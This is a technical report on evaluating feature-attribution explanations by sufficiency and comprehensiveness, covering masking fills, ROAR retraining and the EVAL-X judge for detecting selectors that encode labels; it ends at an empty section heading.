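# Using a second model to test whether an explanation's stated reasons are sufficient

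## What the test asks and what its scores mean

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why they made a decision by reading their millions of numerical settings. A common way to explain a decision is to identify part of the input, such as a few words or a patch of pixels, as the reason for the label. To test that explanation, a researcher can show only that part to a second model or a person and ask for the label. If they give the same label as the classifier, the part was sufficient. The researcher can then show them everything except that part, and if they are less likely to give that label, the part was necessary.

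Take a short film review with some of its words highlighted:

> The plot drags in the middle, but **the two leads are superb** and **I left the cinema smiling**.

The test has three components. The *explained model* is the classifier whose label is being explained; here it labels the review positive. The *selector* picks the words in bold. It may be a separate network, or a formula that scores each word's influence on the explained model and keeps the top few. The *judge* predicts the label from a cut-down text. The bold words are the *highlight*, which papers on text usually call a rationale, and the remainder ("The plot drags in the middle, but … and") is the *complement*. *Masking* means hiding words or pixels by deleting them or replacing them with a fixed or random value.

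Write x for the full input, h for the highlight, x∖h for the complement and ŷ for the label that the explained model gave to the full input. That label stays fixed throughout. With p for the judge's confidence, the two scores are:

sufficiency gap = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | h)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖h)

Suppose the judge's confidence in "positive" is 0.92 on the full review, 0.88 on the highlight and 0.35 on the complement (invented numbers). The sufficiency gap is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the judge is nearly as confident with the bold words alone as with the full review. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so removing the bold words removes most of that confidence. With only two labels, 0.35 for positive means 0.65 for negative, so the judge's prediction switches to negative. This makes sense because the remaining words are a complaint about the plot.

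Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency gap means that the judge is more confident when given only the highlight than when given the whole review, which is unsurprising if the selector left out contrary evidence. Negative comprehensiveness is stranger, because it means that removing the supposed reason made the judge more confident.

A small gap also means little unless we know the judge's confidence on an empty input. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that looks for personal attacks and a Wikipedia comment reading "makes sense . have a good one ." Annotators highlighted nothing because the comment contained no attack. The classifier leaned so heavily towards "no attack" that the empty highlight lowered its confidence by only 0.029, a near-perfect score. The paper's correction compares the highlight's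 gap with the gap of an empty input, and amounts to 1 − gap(h) / gap(empty). If the judge of the film review gives "positive" 0.50 on an empty input, the empty gap is 0.42 and the corrected score is 1 − 0.04/0.42, or about 0.90.

### Where the test came from

Sufficiency began in this field as a training goal. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a classifier from two networks, one that selects words and one that predicts the label from those words alone. They trained the pair together on beer reviews, without labels showing which words to select. Training penalised errors in the predicted rating, each selected word, and each switch between selected and unselected words. The last penalty favours whole phrases over scattered words. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On about a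 thousand reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence, 96% of the words selected for appearance fell in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a selector based on attention, the weights a network uses to combine its input words.

Training a selector this way doesn't reward it for collecting all the evidence, because one strong phrase is enough to predict the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) therefore added the condition that the text outside the highlight should leave the label distinctly more uncertain than the highlight does.

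In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned the two conditions into scores that researchers could apply to classifiers they had already trained, defining sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the formulas above. They collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, including 2,000 film reviews averaging 774 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many selectors give every word a weight without setting a cutoff. For those, they either kept as many top-weighted words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question and offered the scores as a first version. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) still state the formulas in the same form in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

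ERASER uses the model being explained to judge its own explanations. A classifier trained on whole reviews was not trained on reviews consisting of ten words of praise. Such a fragment is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the training data, and the classifier's confidence may depend more on how unusual the fragment is than on how much evidence its words provide. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, addressed this problem by training a separate judge on inputs with random parts masked. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can inflate ERASER scores without changing any labels or highlights.

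### The same word with opposite signs

Anyone who compares sufficiency numbers across papers has to check the direction first. DeYoung and colleagues report the drop in confidence, so smaller is better. Hsia and colleagues negate it. Carton and colleagues subtract it from one and treat negative gaps as zero, and *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) does the same. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use the version corrected for a blank input. The habit has not settled with time. In May 2026 Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, reported sufficiency as lower-is-better, while Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, reported it as higher-is-better and changed the quantity too, counting the share of inputs whose label survives. The invented film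 review gets a different number under each convention:

| Who uses it | What they compute | Film review | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues; Muscato and colleagues | full input minus highlight | 0.04 | smaller |
| Hsia and colleagues | highlight minus full input | −0.04 | larger |
| Carton and colleagues | one minus the gap, negative gaps set to zero | 0.96 | larger |
| Namazov and colleagues | the same, rescaled against a blank input | 0.90 | larger |
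| Banerjee and colleagues | 1 if the label survives, 0 if it changes | 1 | larger |

The rest of this report gives sufficiency as the result on the full input minus the result on the highlight alone, so a smaller gap is better. Comprehensiveness is less confusing because all the papers in the table use the same convention, in which a larger value is better.

The word "sufficiency" also covers other kinds of measure. A catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists one that involves no masking. It groups inputs that have the same explanation and counts how many of them also share a label.

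### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call a highlight good may mean that it supports the true label, that it shows what the explained model relied on, or that it convinces a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) introduced the usual terms for the last two. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

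A highlight can be faithful and still fail to support the correct label. Suppose a crude classifier that only counts words of praise labels the review "Not the superb thriller the poster promises" as positive. The selector highlights "superb", and that word alone produces the same label. The highlight shows exactly what the classifier used, even though the label is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want true labels kept out of faithfulness tests. A wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and scoring against true labels rewards highlights for matching what the model *should* have done.

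Words that are sufficient for a human reader can also be insufficient for the model. In one example from Carton and colleagues, a sentence about a man who sits on a couch is paired with the claim that the man is lying down. Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" (the dataset's spelling), which are enough for a human reader to see the contradiction. The classifier got the contradiction right from the full text, but its confidence collapsed when it was given only those two words, producing a sufficiency gap of 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, so the classifier did depend on those words.

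In ERASER's results on film reviews, the most plausible ranking of words was not the most faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the words used by one classifier. Attention weights agreed best with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of ranking agreement. LIME, a method that repeatedly perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output, scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 of random ranking. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the top-ranked words hurts the classifier, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random ranking. The sufficiency gaps were nearly equal, at 0.093 for LIME and 0.097 for attention. Some of LIME's advantage on comprehensiveness may arise because both LIME and the test work by removing words.

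In a starker case from law, Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then extracted highlights with two methods. The better method, from Brinner and Zarrieß's *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2023), scored 0.61 on corrected sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for random highlights, and it also led on comprehensiveness. In seven of ten cases, a legal expert who saw only its highlights found that they neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. For the other method, it was nine of ten. Many of the highlights were fragments that influenced the classifier but meant nothing to a lawyer, such as "stated that, based" or "000 . 8 . on 28". The study is small, with ten cases and one expert, and the better method's high scores are not very surprising because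 it searches directly for highlights that do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The gap can also appear without any change to the classifier. Banerjee and colleagues had language models label texts, copy out the words that served as evidence, and write an explanation either in the language of the text or in English. On Hindi sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Asking one of the models to explain in English rather than Hindi raised the overlap between its evidence and people's highlights from 0.417 to 0.467. But masking that evidence changed the label in 46% of cases, down from 72%, while accuracy hardly changed. In one pair, the evidence for "she used an umbrella because of the rain" was reduced to "it was raining", which sounds reasonable, but masking those words did not change the label. This loss of comprehensiveness appeared in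 all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while the gain in overlap appeared in only some. Overlap is also only a proxy for plausibility, and it correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that a test of faithfulness should never rely on human opinions of an explanation's quality. If people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with the classifier's reasoning.

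Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't rely on human opinion, but they don't measure faithfulness directly either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the decision process itself, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two highlights in opposite orders. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also shows that one prediction often has several correct explanations in terms of input features. For example, if a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone would have been enough for the prediction, a highlight of just one has a tiny sufficiency gap and almost no comprehensiveness, but it is not obviously a bad explanation.

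The choice of judge largely determines which of the three questions a score helps answer. When the explained model judges its own highlights, the scores are evidence about faithfulness, subject to the problem with out-of-distribution inputs. A separate judge trained on the true labels tests whether the highlight supports the true label, so Hsia and colleagues describe the 2021 judge as closer to justifying the label than to explaining the model. Jethani and colleagues also allow the judge to learn from a trained model's outputs instead of the true labels, which brings the test back towards the explained model. When the judge is a person, the result also depends on what that person knows and expects, as the lawyer's verdict on the court cases did.

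## Choosing the judge and hiding the rest of the input

Two judges can disagree about the same highlights. In *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, Shah and Sheppard trained a network to tell cats from dogs and used LIME to find the most important patches of each photograph. When they hid everything except the top five patches, the same network often misclassified the images, mostly mistaking dogs for cats. But a new network trained only on those five-patch images scored about 90% on whole photographs. The pattern reversed for sunflowers in a second dataset, of flowers. The original network recognised sunflower highlights of 25 patches better than whole sunflowers, while networks trained on the highlights mostly mistook sunflowers for daisies.

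The two tests ask different things. Giving the highlight back to the original network shows whether it is enough for that network, and training a new network shows whether the highlights contain enough to teach the classes to anyone. There are four main ways to automate the judge:

- Run the explained model on the masked input. Does it keep its label when it sees only the highlight?
- Mask a whole dataset with the selector and train a new model on the result. How much information about the label is in the part that remains?
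- Train a separate model on randomly masked inputs, so that it is used to gaps, and show it the highlight. Does the highlight support the label? (The next section covers this judge.)
- Train nothing and search the data. Does every input with the same highlighted values get the same label?

### Why blanking alone can lower confidence

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much damage masking does by itself. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, and it labelled 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the evidence, and the first network couldn't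 use it because it had never seen such images.

Sufficiency tests are especially exposed to this problem, because showing a small highlight alone means blanking nearly everything else.

A useless highlight can also look sufficient if the fill itself favours the label under test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images made up entirely of fill, and for most fills the network still predicted a class with high confidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) likewise reports high confidence on completely black images. This is one more reason to record the judge's confidence on an empty input.

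Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual account of the problem is not quite right. For one trained model, they point out, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but outputs on masked inputs can depend partly on the random starting weights and the training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative, and then explains each label by swapping the word for BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. Every score now depends on the model's output for a lone placeholder, which never appeared in the training data, so that output depends largely on the starting weights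 and settings.

This seems the better argument. It also explains why a score that appears to show an explanation is faithful can change when a developer retrains the same model with a different random seed.

### Deleting, filling and repainting

The simplest way to hide a word in text is to delete it and close the gap. Hase and colleagues compared this with four alternatives on two language models, hiding 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random and using accuracy to judge how well the models handled the altered text. The two best methods were replacing the hidden words with the model's own placeholder and switching off the model's attention to them. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method, and replacing words with a vector of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model, then averaging the model's predictions over them, was regularly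 more than ten points worse. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because plausible new words can mislead even a classifier that handles them well.

Pixels removed from an image have to be replaced with something, and the choice of fill can decide which selector scores best. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 selectors on deletion, which removes pixels from the most important down and tracks how fast confidence falls. They tried eleven fills, including black, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the selectors changed with the fill.

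They also proved that this happens even with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, two features might have weights 2 and 1 and values 0.1 and 1 (invented numbers). Replacing a feature with zero changes the total by weight times value, which is 0.2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the total on average by half the weight, which is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. A selector that ranks features by weight times value therefore scores best when the fill is zero, while one that ranks by weight alone scores best when the fill is noise. Both results are valid because the two fills define "without this feature" differently.

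Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the image close to the model's training data. They measured removal by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Existing fills that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Picard and colleagues also tested insertion, which resembles a sufficiency test because it starts from a fully filled image and adds the most important pixels first. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Insertion rankings stayed fairly stable across fills, but they attribute this to the test rewarding selectors that quickly bring the image close to the training data.

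An image generator can fill the hidden parts of an image with a realistic background, but it can also put back the evidence the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good selector highlights the snow and the tester removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's confidence doesn't fall, so the correct highlight looks unnecessary. A sufficiency test could fail in the same way. If the highlight is the dog alone and the generator surrounds it with snow, the classifier keeps its label and the wrong highlight passes.

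Picard and colleagues instead make a separate fill for each model. They optimise an image until the signal entering the network's last layer is close to zero, so that the image is nearly empty for that network, and use this image for every input. It did better than the other fills on removal and strangeness combined, though the optimiser may not find the best such image.

Practice is still mixed among papers from 2026. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* computes noise separately for each image to keep it close to the training data. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two fills because the scores are known to be sensitive to such settings. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained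 Information* hides 5% of the tokens at a time and counts how often the label flips instead of how far confidence falls. Tests should use at least two fills, since adding a second takes little extra work. If two selectors swap ranks when the fill changes, the test hasn't shown which is better.

### Getting the model used to gaps

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well. In 2021 Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every input to the training data, with the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words left in. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of hiding words almost vanished.

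Training the model on masked copies also made many explanations look worse. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights for each input and kept the one with the best score. The average sufficiency gap, where zero is a perfect score, was −1.5 points with an ordinary model and 15.4 with a model trained on masked copies. Comprehensiveness also fell, from 55.8 to 31.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find words that push confidence to one extreme when the masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. A near-zero gap from an ordinary model is therefore weaker evidence of sufficiency than it appears, especially if the selector searched for highlights with a small gap.

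Somebody has to train the deployed model this way from the start, so the approach doesn't help an auditor with a finished classifier. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs, and they never hide a larger share of the input in the test than in training. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so that they knew the correct order of quality. In one experiment on small photographs, removing the highlighted pixels should have given a correlation of −1 with that order. Their method gave −0.60, while masking without any training gave +0.81, close to the reverse of the correct order. Because of the limit on masking, a sufficiency test can't present a small highlight by itself unless the fine-tuning hid most of the input. It can only remove part of what lies outside the highlight.

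### ROAR, step by step

ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, is the method that Hooker and colleagues built on their finding about blanked images. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use a selector to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
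4. Train a new network from scratch on each copy, five times over, since training runs vary.
5. Measure accuracy on the test images with the same share removed. The lower the accuracy, the more useful information the selector found.

The control is the same procedure with randomly chosen pixels. ROAR removes the highlighted pixels, so it tests whether they are necessary. Hooker and colleagues also ran the sufficiency version, which keeps the top pixels and fills in the rest. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for both tests. The first three selectors are gradients (how strongly a tiny change in each pixel moves the output) and two refinements of them. The last two combine 15 noisy copies of the gradients.

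| How the selector ranks pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

ROAR became famous for its removal column, where three popular selectors did worse than random. The results in the other column, where the network keeps each selector's top pixels, are almost the reverse. The same three selectors beat random, and VarGrad, which did best under removal, comes last. Hooker and colleagues gave the keeping version less weight because it separated the selectors less sharply, but it is the relevant version for testing sufficiency.

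### What retraining measures

The simplest objection is that the retrained network is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. For example, the explained model might rely on "superb" in the film review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant". If the selector highlights "superb", a model retrained without that word can learn to use "brilliant" instead, so accuracy hardly falls even though the highlight was right.

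Hooker and colleagues' demonstration has the same ambiguity. They made artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the twelve uninformative features first, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But all sixteen features share the same noise, so a model fitted to all of them uses the twelve to cancel noise in the other four, and removing the twelve did hurt that model. ROAR correctly showed that the label can be predicted without the twelve features, but misleadingly suggested that the original model didn't rely on them.

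A selector can also do well under ROAR because of the shape of its masks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither based on a model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. They then blurred the importance maps of various selectors, which makes the masks more block-like and cannot add any information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 it improved the score on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the outline of the removed pixels from giving away the label. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry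 the maps are alongside any ROAR score.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces popular selectors' poor ROAR results to negative scores. Many selectors give a feature a positive score if it supports the label and a negative score if it counts against it. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features stay in the image, where they may still provide a lot of information about the label.

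For example, suppose a hooked beak adds 1 to a network's raw score for "kite" and 2 to its raw score for "eagle". The network turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the beak lowers the probability of "kite" even though it raises the raw score. A correct selector therefore gives the beak a negative score. ROAR leaves the beak in the picture, and the new network learns to recognise kites by the remaining features, including the beak. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the selector poorly even though its explanation is correct.

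Cai and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to remove features by the size of their score, ignoring its sign. The other is to keep the top features instead of removing them. They prefer the second for judging whether a selector finds what influenced the decision. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, and in the fastest version they adjust only the network's last layer. This version uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the passes through them, so it is about 100 times faster than keeping the top features and retraining in full. The judge also stays much closer to the explained model because everything before the last layer is frozen.

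Cai and colleagues tested the repairs on three small image datasets with 90% of each image hidden. Under ROAR, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random. Under each version that keeps the top features, integrated gradients came first. They had expected that order from theory and count the agreement in favour of their method, but this is only modest support, because such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds. A later result is more reassuring because it shows that the repaired test can still give a favoured selector a poor score. On ImageNet with SwinT, a newer type of network, integrated gradients did hardly better than random.

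The repairs don't remove the problem of mask shape. Song and colleagues mostly used squared scores, which rank features by size regardless of sign, and blurring still helped. When the tester keeps pixels, the bias may reverse. A scattered tenth of the pixels gives a coarse view of the whole scene, which could be why random pixels beat VarGrad in the right-hand column of the table.

### Checking without a trained judge

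All the judges so far have to interpret an input with parts hidden, whereas a lookup uses only complete inputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the highlight is "income under 20,000 and two missed payments". The tester finds every applicant in the records who meets both conditions and counts how many the model refused. If it refused 323 out of 340 (invented numbers), the highlight is 95% sufficient. This is the DFKI catalogue's measure without masking, which it credits to Dasgupta and colleagues (2022). The catalogue also allows matches between explanations that are similar but not identical.

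*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies a strict version of this test to models that predict how a business or hospital process will end. Each input is a sequence of events. The algorithm looks for the shortest opening stretch for which every sequence in the data that starts the same way gets the same prediction. It adds sequences from a simulator of the process to provide more cases to compare, so every comparison is with a sequence that could plausibly happen.

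The strict lookup works poorly when exact matches are rare. If only one sequence has a certain opening, no other sequence can contradict it, so the opening passes untested. Long phrases and patches of pixels almost never recur exactly, so the lookup suits tables, event logs and other data with a limited set of values. The number of matches should appear next to the score, because 3 out of 3 is much weaker evidence than 340 out of 340.

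| Question | Judge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model keep its label on the highlight alone? | The explained model, with at least two fills | The blanks may change the label |
| The same, when the tester also controls training | The explained model, trained with masked copies | Changes the model in use |
| The same, for a finished model and many highlights | The explained model with its last layer fine-tuned on highlights | Mask shape may affect the score |
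| Do the highlights hold enough information to learn the labels? | A new model trained on the highlights | Says little about the explained model |
| Does this highlight support the label for a judge used to gaps? | A separate model trained on random masks | May rely on different features from the explained model |
| Do all known cases with these values get the same label? | A lookup in the data | Rare highlights pass untested |

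## Testing sufficiency with a judge trained on randomly masked inputs

ROAR trains a new judge on each selector's masked images, so the judge can learn patterns in how the selector masks images as well as the evidence they contain. Jethani and colleagues showed that this problem is severe when the selector is itself a trained network. Their alternative, EVAL-X, is a judge trained on randomly masked inputs and given a selector's highlights only after training.

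### How one pixel can carry the label

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained their selector together with a second network, the *predictor*, which predicts the label from the selected words. Several later methods do the same. L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), selects a fixed number of features per input. A similar method, INVASE, lets the number vary and penalizes each selected feature. Both are fast because a trained selector explains a new input in one pass, while LIME runs the classifier many times.

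The selector reads the whole input, so it can infer the label and pass it on through its choice of features. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a plain-language account on Neil Jethani's website, describes a selector that picks a pixel on the left of a photograph for a dog and one on the right for a cat. The pixel may show only background, but the predictor is trained at the same time and learns that left means dog, so the pair predict well together. Hsia and colleagues give a text example in which the selector picks a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. This is called *encoding*, which means that the label is conveyed by the choice of what to highlight rather than by the highlighted content.

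In their first lemma, Jethani and colleagues prove that a jointly trained selector and predictor can encode the label with at most one selected feature per input, provided there are no more classes than features. The selector can pick feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on, so the predictor only has to check which feature is visible. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has more than enough features to encode the ten classes this way.

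Joint training also favours the code over real evidence, because the training objective rewards correct predictions and limits the number of selected features with a cap or a penalty. The code needs only one pixel to signal an 8, while recognising the digit from its shape may take dozens.

L2X was meant to find the features that carry the most information about the label. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), its selections can be interpreted this way only if the explained model outputs the true label probabilities and the predictor outputs the true probability of the label given the selected values. A predictor that has learned "left means dog" fails the second condition.

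Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) retells a medical example from the EVAL-X paper, in which a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. A heart scan is informative if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can read the troponin value, highlight the appropriate image and leave troponin out. This doesn't hurt the predictor's performance, because it can infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

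### Training the judge

EVAL-X works as follows:

1. For each training example, toss a fair coin for every feature and hide the features that come up tails.
2. Train a network to predict the true label from what remains, with new coin tosses each time.
3. Freeze the network. It is now the judge.
4. Run a selector on test inputs, hide everything outside its highlights, and give the judge the result.
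5. Compare the judge's accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor on the same highlights.

A large drop in step 5 indicates encoding. Jethani and colleagues look for a "sharp decline", for which Hsia and colleagues set a threshold of 10%. One judge can score any number of selectors, whereas ROAR requires retraining for each one.

To see why the coin tosses matter, suppose the training data contain 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, and a certain pixel on the left is black in all of them. A selector using the code shows that pixel only for dogs. In its highlights, the pixel is visible in 1,000 dogs and no cats, so a judge retrained on them would learn to answer "dog" with full confidence. With coin tosses, the pixel is visible in about 500 dogs and 500 cats, so neither its colour nor its visibility reveals anything about the label. The judge's best answer from that pixel alone is 50:50, and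 the highlight fails the test.

The general argument is short. Let r be the random mask and x_r the values it leaves visible. The judge's training goal is to maximise the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. The best possible output is then the probability of the label given everything the judge receives, including the positions of the gaps. Since the coin tosses don't depend on the input, those positions add nothing once the visible values are known:

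p(y | x_r, r) = p(y | x_r)

Because random masks don't depend on the input, a perfectly trained judge outputs p(y | x_s), the true probability of the label given only the visible values. A selector's mask s depends on the input, so p(y | x_s, s) can differ from p(y | x_s). Puli and colleagues use this difference to define encoding.

### REAL-X, a selector trained against the same kind of judge

Jethani and colleagues also used random masks to build a better selector. In REAL-X, the predictor learns only from coin-toss masks, just like the judge. The selector gives each feature a probability of being kept, draws a highlight h from those probabilities, and receives the score

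log q(y | h) − λ × (number of selected features)

where q is the predictor's confidence in the true label and λ is the price of a feature. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the predictor's confidence in "positive" is 0.60 given one word of a review, 0.90 given two words and 0.92 given three (invented numbers). The second word raises the logarithm by 0.41, which is well worth the price. The third raises it by only 0.02, so the selector does better without it.

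The selector either keeps or drops each feature, so gradient descent, which trains a network through small adjustments, doesn't apply directly. REAL-X estimates the effect of each adjustment from random draws and uses a smoothed version of the choice to make the estimates less noisy. The predictor never trains on the selector's highlights, so it cannot learn to infer the answer from which features the selector keeps. Training the predictor first or alongside the selector gave similar results.

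As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and selector training method as REAL-X but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. The difference between the two should therefore come from the masks used to train the predictor.

### Results on digits and chest X-rays

They compared the four methods on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Networks given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy on digits and 78.0% on X-rays. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of those networks. The table gives accuracy from the highlights alone.

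| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, judge | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

L2X selected one pixel per digit. From that pixel, its own predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time, while the judge did hardly better than random guessing among ten digits. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none.

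INVASE's drop from 93.1% to 50.3% is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues report that INVASE trained poorly on these images and selected much the same pixels whatever the digit. If it had always selected exactly the same pixels, its selections couldn't have encoded anything, and a perfect judge would have been at least as accurate on those pixels as INVASE's own predictor. The drop must therefore come from small variations in its selections, errors by the judge, or both. A sharp drop is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the selector has learned a code.

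Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a good highlight should include the edges of both. REAL-X selected areas around the margins of the heart, while the other methods left out many of the important pixels. With only 300 test images, each accuracy is uncertain by about five or six percentage points. The judge's results for L2X, INVASE and BASE-X are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the result for REAL-X is clearly better.

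REAL-X had an advantage because it trained its selector against a predictor built the same way as the judge. Two radiologists also preferred its highlights, so the advantage is less likely to explain the whole result.

Even so, accuracy was 7.1 points lower on digits and 4.7 points lower on X-rays with the judge than with REAL-X's own predictor. Both networks learned from coin-toss masks and have the same ideal output, so a code between selector and predictor can't be the cause. More likely, the selector found highlights that suited quirks of its own predictor, which the separately trained judge didn't share. A tester should expect a drop of roughly this size even without encoding, and this drop isn't far below the 10% threshold.

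Later results for REAL-X were uneven. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) compared ten selectors on medical data, scoring each by the judge's performance averaged over all highlight sizes. REAL-X came first on heart recordings and second from last on photographs of the retina. On hospital discharge notes it failed to train with five different penalties, which they attribute to the difficulty of training on all-or-nothing choices. The averaging may have disadvantaged REAL-X, because it is trained to find one small set of features, not a ranking that works at every size.

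### Small highlights and weak judges

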